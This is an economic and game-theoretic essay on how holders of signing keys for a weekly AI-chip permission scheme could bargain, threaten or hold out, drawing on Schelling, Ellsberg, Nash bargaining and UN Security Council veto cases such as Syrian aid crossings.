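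Suppose the users must also agree, because they have to accept the terms and make any payment. The users, counted as one party, and the three holders can agree in 24 different orders. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the last party to agree is always pivotal. Each of the four comes last in six of those orders, so each has an index of 1/4.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, the users are pivotal whenever at least two holders have agreed before them. This happens when the users come third or fourth, which is half the time. The three holders share the other half equally, so each has an index of 1/6.

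The result depends on including the users. If only the three holders were counted, each would have an index of 1/3 under both rules, because each rule treats them identically. The index would then not show that a 2-of-3 rule shifts power from the holders to everyone else.

#### Undercutting

Another approach is to look for stable divisions of the gain, in which no group of parties could do better by making a separate deal among themselves. The set of these divisions is called the core.

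Suppose the chips are worth 10 to users and nothing to the holders. Under a 2-of-3 rule, if users pay 1 to each of holders A, B and C and keep 7, they could drop C, get valid signatures from A and B, and share the saved payment with them. C would then offer to sign for less than A or B. The users can always leave out one holder, whatever the holders charge, so the only division in the core gives all 10 to the users.

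Under a 3-of-3 rule, the users cannot leave out any holder. Any division of the 10 is in the core as long as nobody gets less than zero, so the users could keep everything or one holder could take everything. The core puts almost no limit on payments to holders under this rule, although it rules out large payments under the other.

| Rule | Users' index | Each holder's index | What each holder can get in the core |
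|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Anything from 0 to 10 |
| 2-of-3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1-of-3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 5-of-5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Anything from 0 to 10 |
| 4-of-5 | 1/3 | 2/15 | 0 |

If we use the index to divide the gain of 10, each holder gets 2.5 under a 3-of-3 rule and about 1.7 under a 2-of-3 rule. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the core gives holders nothing. The results differ because the index averages over every possible order, including those in which a holder is decisive, while the core lets users keep looking for a cheaper signature until no holder can charge for one.

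Real negotiations would probably fall somewhere in between. Users might not have time to play three international bodies off against each other before a weekly deadline. The index also treats every order as equally likely. If two of the bodies usually agreed and the third usually disagreed with them, the bodies' real influence could be very different from 1/6 each.

Collusion would also undo much of the benefit of a 2-of-3 rule. If A and B promised to sign only together, C's signature would be useless without theirs, and the pair would have a veto. Counted as one party, the pair would get half of the gain under the index, and C would get nothing. A and B would get 2.5 each, the same as under a 3-of-3 rule.

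Neither measure fits a holder that refuses because it thinks AI has become dangerous. Such a holder isn't trying to get a share of the gain, and users may have nothing to offer that would change its mind.

### When separate owners ask for too much

So far, we have assumed that the parties know what the chips are worth and always reach a deal. Older work in economics examines how owners of complementary things, each useless without the others, can fail to agree or set prices so high that they lose the sale.

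The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described the problem in 1838. Suppose one company controls all the copper, another controls all the zinc, and manufacturers need both to make brass. If the copper company raises its price, manufacturers make less brass and buy less zinc. Each company ignores the loss its price increases cause the other. Brass ends up more expensive than if one company owned both metals, and the two companies earn less in total.

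Key holders would be in a similar position. Suppose they don't know how much users would pay for next week's permission, and consider any amount from 0 to 12 equally likely. Each holder names a price. The users pay if they value the permission at more than the total of these prices, and otherwise the chips stop. Assume for now that the holders get no benefit from the chips themselves.

A single holder would do best by asking for 6. The users would pay in half of all weeks, so the holder would earn an average of 3 a week. Three separate holders would each ask for 3, or 9 in total. The chips would run in a quarter of weeks, and each holder would earn an average of 0.75. All three would be better off if they agreed to charge 2 each. But if only one cut its price to 2, the chips would run in a third of weeks and its average income would fall to about 0.67, so no holder has a reason to cut its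 price alone.

If each holder also valued a week of compute at 2, it would ask for less, and the chips would run in about 58 percent of weeks with one holder and 38 percent with three. These figures are far too pessimistic as a forecast, because real holders would know more about what users could afford and would change their demands after a refusal. But they show how greed alone could stop the chips even if nobody wanted that.

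They also reverse one of the earlier results. Holders got more by bargaining separately when everyone knew the value of the chips, but they get less that way when nobody knows the users' limit. Users would be better off facing a bloc in both cases.

*The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), by the legal scholar Michael Heller, describes a real example from Moscow in the 1990s. Many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from metal kiosks on the street outside. Different public bodies and enterprises held separate rights to sell a shop, lease it, occupy it or collect its rent, and any of them could block its use. Heller called this an anticommons, where too many people can keep others out and a valuable resource goes to waste. A commons, such as a shared pasture, has the opposite problem, because too many people may use it and exhaust it. The empty shops are evidence that people don't always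 find a deal that would benefit them all.

#### Who would pay the holder?

The users might also have trouble agreeing among themselves. Because signing is all-or-nothing, a company that paid for a signature would also be paying for its competitors' chips to run. Each company would prefer to let the others pay, and could claim it hardly needed the chips.

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied this kind of problem in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990). A group has to raise money for a project that would benefit its members, but only each member knows how much they value it, and nobody can force them to contribute. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, the chance of funding the project approaches zero as the group grows, even if the total benefit is certain to exceed the cost. In a large group, what one member says hardly affects whether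 the project goes ahead, so almost everyone understates how much they value it.

Millions of businesses use AI chips, but a few companies own most of them. According to the research group Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Five companies could negotiate a joint payment much more easily than millions could. Governments could also raise the money through taxes, so contributions would no longer be voluntary.

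A holder might find it easier to put its demand to one government, which can lower a tariff or change its policy on its own authority. But the holder could expect less, because that government would consider only its own losses. If the country's users accounted for 4 of the 10 and the holder still valued the chips at 2, Nash's formula would give a payment of 1 instead of 4. The other countries would benefit without paying, unless the holder made a separate demand of each.

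### How much a week of AI computing is worth

Nobody publishes a figure for V, but company accounts give an idea of its size. The weekly amounts below are the reported totals divided by 13 weeks for a quarter or 52 for a year.

| Measure | Reported amount | Amount per week |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, third quarter of 2026 | Over $210 billion | About $16 billion |
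| Nvidia's data center revenue, quarter to October 25, 2026 | $107.6 billion | About $8.3 billion |
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, at their annual rates in fall 2026 | About $151 billion | About $2.9 billion |

The capital spending figure, from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, was 84 percent higher than a year before, and the four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Nvidia reported that its data center revenue had risen 110 percent in a year. The last row combines Anthropic's $81 billion, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), with roughly $70 billion for OpenAI, from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Both are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year.

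The three amounts overlap, so we can't add them up. The large technology companies buy chips from Nvidia, and AI developers pay some of the same companies for computing. The capital spending includes things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Spending on chips in a given week also differs from the value of using them that week. Google expects its servers to last six years, so it is mostly paying for future computing.

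Revenue from AI services is closer to V, but $2.9 billion a week is probably too low. That figure covers only two companies and leaves out the computing that Google and Meta use for their own products. Customers also generally value a service at more than they pay for it, and hundreds of millions of people use AI for free. A short halt, however, might only delay some work. A company that lost a week of AI coding could catch up on part of it later, but a hospital or bank that relied on AI every hour could not. A six-month halt could therefore cause much more than 26 times the loss of a one-week halt.

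Users would also have bills to pay while the chips were off. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the $451.6 billion comes to about $2.1 billion a week, compared with current weekly revenue of about $1.6 billion. Some contracts might excuse payment during a halt, but Anthropic would still be in a poor position to wait.

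Even the largest owners have less cash to fall back on than they did. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70 percent in a year to a combined $62 billion at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, it was negative for all of them except Microsoft.

The stakes are also rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that the combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It has since reached about $151 billion. If governments had adopted Buterin's rule in January 2026, these two companies alone would have had about five times as much revenue to lose by the end of November as when the rule was adopted.

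As a rough estimate, we can take the two companies' revenue as V and assume that the holders have nothing of their own to lose. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the Nash formula would then have given each holder about $0.14 billion a week in January and about $0.73 billion a week ($38 billion a year) by late November.

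## When a threat to withhold is believable

Nash's formula assumes that the chips stop if the parties disagree. But a key holder can still sign after the users reject its demand. In the example with one holder, a week without chips costs the users 10 and the holder 2. Once the users have refused to pay 4, the holder loses 2 if it doesn't sign and nothing if it does, so the users may expect it to sign anyway.

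In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg describes this kind of situation as a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish the victim. The table applies this game to the chips, with gains and losses measured against an ordinary week in which the holder signs without getting anything in return.

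| | Holder signs | Holder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Users pay 4 | Users −4, holder +4 | Users −14, holder +2 |
| Users pay nothing | Users 0, holder 0 | Users −10, holder −2 |

The holder does better by signing in both rows, so the users have no reason to pay unless they think it might refuse anyway. If a payment would secure the signature, they should pay when they think the chance of a refusal is above 40 percent. At 40 percent, the expected loss from a refusal is 40 percent of 10, or 4, which equals the payment.

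Threats sometimes work even when carrying them out would hurt the person making them. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, describes people who cross a busy street against the lights and make trucks stop for them. A collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver, but the driver still has to stop if the pedestrian seems certain to keep walking.

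### When refusing pays

A refusal can be worth its cost if it might change the users' minds. Let q be the chance that refusing for a week wins a concession that the holder would not otherwise get. Let T be the total value of that concession to the holder, and c the holder's loss from the halt. On average, refusing pays if:

q·T > c

T can be much larger than a week's stakes because a concession may last. A tariff cut worth 0.2 a week to the holder is worth 10 over 50 weeks. If q = 0.3, T = 10 and c = 2, the holder can expect to gain 3 and lose 2, so it does better by refusing. If q, the chance of a concession, fell below 0.2, it would do worse by refusing.

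The same test works for a longer dispute if q and c don't change from week to week. With a 30 percent chance each week, the holder would wait 3.3 weeks on average, lose about 6.7 and gain 10.

In practice, a week without a concession would probably lower q, the chance that the users concede in the next week. Suppose the users are equally likely to be stubborn or flexible. Stubborn users never concede, and flexible users have a 60 percent chance of conceding each week, so q starts at 30 percent. If a week passes without a concession, the chance that the users are flexible falls from 50 to about 29 percent, and q falls to about 17 percent. The holder should now sign. Users who can work this out will expect the halt to last only a week, which may persuade them to sit through it.

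So q depends partly on what the users expect the holder to do next. *Threats without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 1996) studies a threatener who can change course after the victim answers. In their model, the threat cannot extract money if carrying it out would leave the threatener at all worse off. By the same reasoning, q is zero if the users are sure that the holder will sign next week whatever they do, and then no concession is large enough to make refusing worthwhile.

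However, the model may underestimate a key holder's chances. In the published version, Shavell and Spier (2002) stress that the model assumes nobody can repeat a threat after carrying it out. That assumption fits a blackmailer who reveals a secret, but a key holder can refuse again next week, and the first refusal may make the second more believable.

### How a holder could make its threat believable

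Buterin's rule makes a refusal easy to carry out. *Credible Commitments*, a university lecture, explains that threats usually work better for deterring an action than for compelling one because of differences in timing, initiative and monitoring. Someone who wants to deter can set up a tripwire and wait, while someone who wants to compel usually has to start doing harm. A key holder that wants a tariff cut is trying to compel, but it can just wait for the current permission to expire.

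But the holder can also change its mind until the last minute. Schelling borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law, where it means the last point at which someone could have prevented a collision. He argues that the advantage in a dispute often goes to the side that has given up its own chance to back down and left the decision to the other. A holder that wanted to use this tactic would have to make it hard for itself to sign.

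Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can make an irrevocable commitment, pledge something they would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he pays more, he forfeits $5,000. The seller can now see that the buyer would be worse off paying $17,000 than not buying. In the chip example, a holder that would forfeit more than 2 by signing without a concession would do better to refuse. A prime minister might create such a forfeit by promising voters that the country's delegates will block the signature until a tariff falls.

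A weakness of forfeits is that the other side can try to cancel them. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Governments could likewise look for a small concession that would let the prime minister claim to have kept the promise.

A holder's governing board could go further by forbidding its staff to sign until the users meet a condition, and then adjourning for two months. Schelling describes a similar case, a buying agent whose directors have approved $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Destroying the key would be more final, but it would leave the holder with nothing to offer. A threat to refuse is useful only if the users also believe that the holder will sign once they meet the condition.

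Ellsberg's third method would be easy for a holder to use, because outsiders cannot measure how much a halt would hurt it. A government might also put an agency that dislikes AI in charge of the key. Schelling describes a similar Cold War suggestion to give German troops their own nuclear weapons, because Soviet leaders would expect the Germans to be less reluctant than Americans to use them.

An international body, especially one that publishes its minutes, would probably find it harder than a government to appear irrational. Schelling retells the story of an anarchist in Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent* who walks freely past the London police because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off. Schelling doubts that a government can keep up such an act forever if it has to look responsible.

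Commitments are dangerous when both sides make them. If the key holder's government has promised its voters that it will not sign without a concession, and the users' governments have promised theirs never to grant one, the chips will stop even though everyone would prefer a deal.

### Signing late

A holder could also pressure the users without ever refusing, by signing so late each week that the permission might not reach the chips in time.

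Suppose signing late creates a 10 percent risk of a lapse, and a lapse would be as harmful as a week's refusal. The holder's expected loss is then 0.2, compared with 2 for refusing. If the concession it wants is worth 10, signing late is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning the concession by more than 2 percentage points. The users' expected loss would be 1, and every data center would have to prepare for a shutdown every week. Both sides would lose less if the holder signed as soon as a lapse began.

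Schelling compares this kind of threat to rocking a boat. Nobody believes a passenger who tells another, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." But if the first passenger rocks the boat hard enough that it might tip, the other may start rowing. In international politics this is brinkmanship, which Schelling defines as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". He describes the brink as a slope that gets steeper, where people may slip even while trying to save themselves.

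Schelling also shows that a small chance of a large punishment works much like a small punishment that is certain. A key holder cannot stop a tenth of the chips for a week, but by signing late it can create a 10 percent risk of stopping all of them. If it signed late every week for ten weeks, the users would lose 10 and the holder 2 on average, the same as from one week's refusal. The two sides would have ten weeks to negotiate, with a 35 percent chance of no lapse in that time.

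For the threat to be believable, the risk of a halt has to be real and partly outside the holder's control. Schelling points out that someone who says only that they "may" carry out a threat admits they still have a choice. If operators could download the permission in seconds, a holder that waited until an hour before the deadline to sign would not frighten anyone. Slow distribution or unreliable equipment might create uncertainty, but engineers could fix those. A divided board that votes on the last evening would be harder to fix, and even its members might not know the result in advance.

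In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and threatens to crash unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver is in danger as soon as the car speeds up, even while the hitchhiker is deciding what to do. The chips could similarly lapse while governments were still drafting the concession, so the holder would want to create the smallest risk that worked.

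A run of near misses would also make the threat less frightening. Schelling is right that surviving one round of Russian roulette gives no reason to think the game is safe, but a weekly deadline gives the users many more observations. If the risk were really 10 percent a week, the chance of 20 weeks without a lapse would be only about 12 percent. After 20 near misses, the users might reasonably suspect that the holder controlled the timing. To keep them worried, the holder might sometimes have to let the chips stop.

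The risk would also grow if several holders used the tactic. If all three signed late each week, each with an independent 10 percent chance of causing a lapse, the weekly chance of a lapse would be about 27 percent.

### Which holders could make the threat

The q·T test suggests that whether a holder's threat is believable depends on the ratio of its loss to its possible gain. The made-up figures below show how different kinds of holder might compare. The last two columns give the chance of a concession above which each tactic would be worth using.

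| Holder | Loss from a week's halt (c) | Value of the concession (T) | Refusing for a week | Signing late, with a 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a large AI industry | 6 | 10 | 60% | 6% |
| State with little AI industry | 1 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| International secretariat | 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 2% |

The first two rows apply if a state controls how one of the three international bodies votes.

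A halt would seriously damage a state with a large AI industry. Its technology companies would lose revenue, and they would probably have enough political influence to make the government regret the halt. Few people would believe a threat to stop the chips over an ordinary trade dispute, but the state could still threaten to sign late, or to refuse over something much more important. If the concession, such as the end of a naval blockade, were worth 100, even a 6 percent chance of getting it would justify a week's refusal.

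A state with little AI industry would have less to lose, though its businesses and hospitals might rely on foreign AI services. It can benefit from a tariff cut or a loan as much as a richer state can, so in this example its threat to refuse is the most believable of the three. The threat becomes less believable if the state expects others to retaliate, because c includes every loss a refusal would cause the holder.

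A secretariat has no exports or tax revenue to lose, so its officials would mainly be risking their budget, jobs and reputation. But it also has less to gain. It might want more staff or wider legal powers, but a tariff cut is no use to an organization that doesn't trade. Because it has less to gain, the secretariat in the table needs a better chance of success than the small state, even though it would lose less from a halt. If it took instructions from its member states, their gains and losses would matter more than its own.

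Some holders might prefer the chips to be off, which would make c negative. The users would readily believe that these holders were willing to refuse, but would doubt that paying would get them a signature. Shavell and Spier find that when a threatener would benefit from carrying out a threat and the game has a fixed end, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries it out. If the game has no fixed end, a series of payments can work, because the threatener holds back to receive the next one. A weekly signature would suit this arrangement, since the users could pay each week and stop if the holder stopped signing. The result may not apply exactly here, because it assumes a threat that nobody can repeat.

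### Repeated demands and reputation

The chips would need a new set of signatures every week, so each dispute would influence the next. Suppose a holder loses 2 units by refusing to sign and wins nothing in that dispute, but gains a reputation for toughness that brings in an extra 0.1 units a week. The holder would recover its loss in 20 weeks.

Economists have studied this kind of reputation by imagining a chain store with shops in 20 towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can respond by sharing the market or by starting a price war, which costs both of them money. Fighting the first few rivals to scare off the rest seems sensible.

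*Reputation and Repeated Games* explains why this plan fails if everybody is fully rational and informed. In the 20th and last town, the chain has no future rivals to scare, so it shares the market. Everyone knows this in advance, so fighting in the 19th town cannot affect the 20th, and the chain shares the market in the 19th too. The same argument applies to the 18th town, and so on back to the first. Economists call this the chain-store paradox because most people would expect the chain to fight.

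If everyone knew which week the signature scheme would end, a key holder that loses from a halt would sign in that final week whatever the users did. A refusal the week before would therefore not frighten them, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier week. Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap but gives no end date, so there is no final week from which to start this reasoning.

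Reputation can matter even when a game has a fixed end, if the players are slightly unsure about each other. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, add a little doubt about the players' payoffs to the chain-store game. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) also show how a chain might fight early to discourage later rivals. If rivals think the chain might be one of the few that enjoy price wars, an ordinary chain can gain by acting like one. This version seems closer to the chip case, because users could not be sure how much a holder valued AI. A holder that disliked halts could refuse early on and pass for one that didn't mind them.

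The users would have a reputation to protect as well. Suppose a holder demands 4 a week, and the users could end the demands by going one week without chips, at a cost of 10. By the third week they would have saved 12 in payments. Any payment would also show the other two holders how much they could get for a signature. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, on a website about risks of extreme suffering, points out that signals to third parties can be relevant to how people respond to extortion. The users might therefore reject a demand much smaller than the loss from a halt. If a holder wants to look tough and the users want to look as though they never pay, each has a reason to accept a halt that would make no sense on its own.

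A holder might avoid this contest by keeping its demands small. Schelling observes that recipients of foreign aid may not believe a donor country that threatens to end all aid over a small misuse of funds, but a threat to make a small cut for each misuse is more convincing. Making a few of these cuts shows that the donor will carry out its threat. A key holder could ask for a committee seat in March and a research grant in June, much as Slovakia and Hungary have attached separate demands to European sanctions votes.

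Demands worth 0.1 a week would add up to 5.2 a year, but refusing any one of them would not be worth a halt. To resist, the users would have to refuse even trivial requests, and a government might struggle to explain to voters why AI services had gone down over a committee seat.

### Safety as a pretext

A holder would rarely need to admit that it was bargaining. It could announce that it had seen warning signs in a new AI system and would not sign until its inspectors had examined the model. This might be true, or the inspectors might be after a competitor's trade secrets. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, so the gains and losses alone would not show whether the holder was extorting or bargaining.

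Buterin himself writes in *d/acc* that many powerful actors who used to act on high-minded principles at least sometimes now pursue their own or their tribe's interests more openly. If the members of international bodies behave this way, those bodies might well find safety reasons for doing what their members wanted.

A real danger would also make a refusal believable without any of the tactics above. Suppose a holder thinks that running the chips next week carries a 1 percent risk of a disaster in which it would lose 300. By refusing, it avoids an expected loss of 3 and gives up 2, so it should refuse even with no chance of a concession. A dishonest holder can claim to have made the same calculation, and outsiders may be unable to check.

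Governments might have good reason to respect a holder's refusal even when it is probably dishonest. Suppose AI is dangerous enough to justify a halt in 0.2 percent of weeks, or about once in ten years, and the holder invents a danger in 1 percent of weeks, or about once in two years. If it always refuses in both cases, only one refusal in six is honest. Suppose also that failing to halt when the danger is real would do 1,000 units of harm, while a week without chips would do 10. Overriding a refusal would then do 167 units of harm on average, so governments would be right to respect it, and a dishonest holder could take advantage of this.

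Using safety as a pretext limits what the holder can ask for. Cutting a tariff doesn't make an AI system safer, so a holder that cited safety and then signed in return for a tariff cut would reveal that safety wasn't its real reason. It would have to ask for something that looked like a safety measure, such as money for a research institute in one of its member states or a testing rule that mainly burdened a rival's companies.

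An honest holder might ask for some of the same things, because an inspection or a new test could resolve its doubts. Outsiders would have reason for suspicion if the holder got the inspection it asked for, found nothing and immediately added another condition. By then, though, the chips might have been off for weeks, and the evidence might be secret because it concerned a military system or a company's unreleased model.

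### Bribing or coercing a single holder

An outsider could also benefit from a halt, such as a government that had fallen behind in AI and wanted time to catch up, or an investor who had bet on chipmakers' shares falling. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the outsider would need only one holder to cooperate.

Suppose the three holders in the earlier table controlled the keys. A week's halt would cost them 6, 1 and 0.2. The outsider could cover the secretariat's loss with a bribe of just over 0.2 a week. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it would have to bribe both the secretariat and the smaller state, for just over 1.2 a week. Bribing an official who operates the signing equipment might be cheaper than either, since that person bears only a tiny part of the loss.

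The outsider would have to keep paying the bribe for as long as it wanted the chips off, and the users could offer more. But a holder can gain from the bribe even without accepting it. Suppose that, in the example with one holder, an outsider offers the holder 3 for each week without chips. A halt would now leave the holder 1 better off instead of 2 worse off, and the users' payment under Nash's formula would rise from 4 to 5.5. A holder that wanted a better price would have a reason to disclose such offers.

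Coercion could cost an outsider even less than bribery. The outsider might threaten an official's family or blackmail the head of the organization. Schelling notes that rotating watchmen and police officers, or pairing them at random, protects them from threats and limits bribery. He also mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which makes it pointless for a robber to threaten a clerk because the clerk cannot open the door.

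A time lock would protect a key holder from someone trying to force a signature, but it would help someone who wanted a halt, because the chips stop when nobody can reach the key. To guard against a halt, the holder would need several officials who could each sign alone, but this would give anyone trying to force a signature more people to threaten.

Suppose each of three holders has a 5 percent chance in a given year of giving in to an outsider who wants a halt. If these chances are independent, the outsider would succeed with at least one holder about 14 percent of the time. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the outsider would need at least two holders to give in, which would happen about 0.7 percent of the time. A real outsider would look for the holder most likely to give in, so that holder's chance may matter more than the average.

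The best argument for leaving a holder this free to refuse is that an honest holder may need that freedom most when under pressure. For example, a government that valued a dangerous military project would push the holders to keep signing. Suppose each holder independently has only a 20 percent chance of resisting. The chips would still stop about 49 percent of the time under a 3-of-3 rule, where one refusal is enough, but only about 10 percent of the time under a 2-of-3 rule, where it takes two.

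An honest holder might also have to refuse before it could prove the danger was real, and keep refusing every week for a year. Fines for refusing, or a duty to justify each refusal in court, would deter some extortion but would also give a hostile government more ways to pressure an honest holder into giving in.

This is a strong argument for protecting refusals, but not for letting a holder sell its signature. A holder that refuses because it fears a catastrophe does not need a tariff cut, so a ban on side payments would do it little harm. The ban would be hard to enforce, though, because governments could hide a payment in an unrelated agreement or describe it as a safety measure.

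## The veto in the UN Security Council

For eighty years, any one of five governments has been able to block a decision of the UN Security Council. The Council's record shows what governments ask for when a decision requires their consent, and how often the others agree to it.

The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN country has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter, which appears in the United Nations' *Voting System*, requires nine votes in favor of any decision. Unless the matter is procedural, these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members."

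In practice, a permanent member blocks a resolution only by voting against it, although this wording suggests that all five must vote yes. A member that dislikes a resolution can abstain and let it pass. In October 2025, the Council renewed its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara by 11 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 2025). If the mission had needed signatures from all five permanent members, it would have ended that month. Under Buterin's rule, key holders cannot abstain, so one with doubts would have to either approve another week or stop every chip.

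Article 27 also requires a country that is a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. This rule does not cover sanctions or military force, so a permanent member can veto those even when it is the target.

### Why five countries have a veto

According to the United Nations, the drafters of the Charter gave the five permanent members the veto because of their key roles in founding the UN and the part they would play in keeping the peace. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the four governments that had called the meeting gave the more practical reason that no great power could be expected to act on something as serious as war because of a decision it had not agreed to.

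Many smaller countries objected to the veto. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them. Their alternative was to have no UN at all, and they accepted the veto.

A veto usually leaves things as they are. For example, the United States has vetoed several resolutions calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and each time the war went on. This can be disastrous for people living through a war, but such a veto only stops the Council from making a new decision.

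### How much power the veto gives on paper

The Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a member's agreement is the one that makes a proposal pass, gives each permanent member about 19.6 percent of the power in the Council and each elected member just under 0.19 percent. An elected member is pivotal only if it is the ninth to agree and all five permanent members are among the eight before it.

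Adding members without a veto has hardly reduced the permanent members' voting power. In 1965, the Council added four elected seats, growing from 11 members to 15. The permanent members' combined share of voting power fell only from 98.7 to 98.14 percent, according to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*. Each elected member's share also fell, because more countries divided the remainder.

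Other indices give very different results. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, compares three of them:

| Index | What it counts | Power of a permanent member relative to an elected one |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | Orders of agreement in which a member is pivotal | About 100 to 1 |
| Banzhaf | Combinations of votes in which a member could change the result by switching | About 10 to 1 |
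| Deegan–Packel | The smallest groups that can pass a resolution, with equal credit for each member of a group | 2.5 to 1 |

One of the lower ratios, about 10 to 1, compares the number of vote combinations in which each type of member could change the result, which is 848 for a permanent member and 84 for an elected one. Another, 2.5 to 1, is based on the smallest groups that can pass a resolution, which contain all five permanent members and four of the ten elected ones. Each permanent member belongs to all of these groups, and each elected member belongs to four-tenths of them. Abe points out that critics of a voting rule can choose an index that makes power look concentrated, while its supporters can choose one that makes power look widely shared.

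These indices leave out abstentions, alliances and, more seriously for the study of holdouts, what happens if a resolution fails. Russia has the same score in a vote to send a new mission as in a vote to renew an existing one, even though vetoing a renewal ends something that people already rely on.

### Aid to Syria

In July 2014, the Council allowed UN agencies to take aid into Syria without the Syrian government's consent, through two border crossings from Turkey, one from Iraq and one from Jordan. The aid went mainly to areas that the government did not control. The Council had to renew this permission regularly. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, argued that aid should go through Damascus.

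| Date | Crossings allowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 4 | 180 days |
| Five renewals, December 2014 to December 2018 | 4 | About a year each |
| January 2020 | 2 | 6 months |
| July 2020 | 1 | 12 months |
| July 2021 | 1 | 6 months, then 6 more after a report |
| July 2022 | 1 | 6 months |
| January 2023 | 1 | 6 months |
| July 2023 | 0 | Permission lapsed |

The cuts began in December 2019, when Russia and China vetoed a renewal that would have kept three crossings open for UN aid to Syria. Three weeks later, on the day the permission was due to expire, the Council renewed only two. Britain and the United States disliked the cut but abstained, because a veto by either would have closed all the crossings. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters likewise accept a school budget they dislike because rejecting it would close the schools.

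Russia and China cast two more vetoes in July 2020, and the Council then kept only the Bab al-Hawa crossing, on the Turkish border. Later renewals also included things Russia wanted, such as support for repairing water and power systems and for sending aid across the front lines from government territory. Shorter terms helped Russia too, since every expiry gave it another chance to negotiate.

Losing the crossing from Jordan was not a concession. It was no longer much use, because the Syrian government had retaken the south in 2018, and the 2019 resolution's drafters had dropped it themselves. The crossing from Iraq was a real loss, because medical supplies for the northeast had come through it.

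In July 2023, Brazil and Switzerland proposed a nine-month renewal. Russia, which wanted six months and had other objections, vetoed the resolution on July 11, a day after the permission had expired. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's own draft.

Two days later, the Syrian government offered to let the UN use Bab al-Hawa for six months. The UN rejected some of the conditions, including a ban on talking to groups the government called terrorists. The two sides reached an agreement in August, and trucks began crossing again in September, about ten weeks after the lapse. In the meantime, other aid came through two crossings the government had opened after an earthquake in February. By refusing, Russia got most of what it had sought since 2019, because UN aid now depended on permission from Damascus.

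The votes to renew the UN's aid crossings into Syria are the best evidence in the Council's record that a holdout gains from renewal votes. Most members wanted the crossings open, and at each deadline they accepted weaker terms rather than lose the crossings altogether. Russia had little to lose from a lapse, since its ally, the Syrian government, could offer the UN another way in.

### Monitoring sanctions on North Korea

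The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 because of its nuclear weapons program. In 2009, it created a panel of experts to investigate how the country evaded them. The sanctions had no end date, but the panel needed renewal every year.

In March 2024, Russia demanded a time limit on the sanctions themselves. The United States and its allies refused, and Russia vetoed the panel's renewal on March 28. Thirteen members voted for renewal, and China abstained. The panel stopped work at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

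If the sanctions had needed renewal every year, Russia could have ended them with a single veto, which would have given it far more power than ending the panel did. Seven months earlier, it had ended UN sanctions on Mali by vetoing their renewal.

Russia may have preferred having no panel to any deal, since the panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was supplying weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine. If so, other governments could have offered very little that would have changed its vote.

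In October 2024, eleven countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, formed a monitoring team of their own. It published its first report in May 2025. The team has no authority from the Council, but it could start without Russia's consent.

### When the reason lies elsewhere

A permanent member can also veto a resolution over something unrelated to it. Macedonia recognized Taiwan in January 1999. A month later, China vetoed the renewal of a UN force that had guarded Macedonia's borders to prevent the Balkan wars from spreading, and the force shut down. China said Macedonia was now stable enough, but few diplomats believed this was the real reason.

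China had already blocked a UN mission of military observers to Guatemala for a similar reason in January 1997. Guatemala supported Taiwan's campaign to join the UN. China allowed the mission ten days later, after talks with the Guatemalan government, which reportedly agreed to stop supporting that campaign.

Macedonia had more to lose than Guatemala, because the veto ended a force that was already protecting it, but Guatemala gave way. Two cases are too few to show much about which kind of veto works better. But China may have gained from the Macedonia veto without any concession, since other countries could see what they might lose by recognizing Taiwan. China lost almost nothing when the force left.

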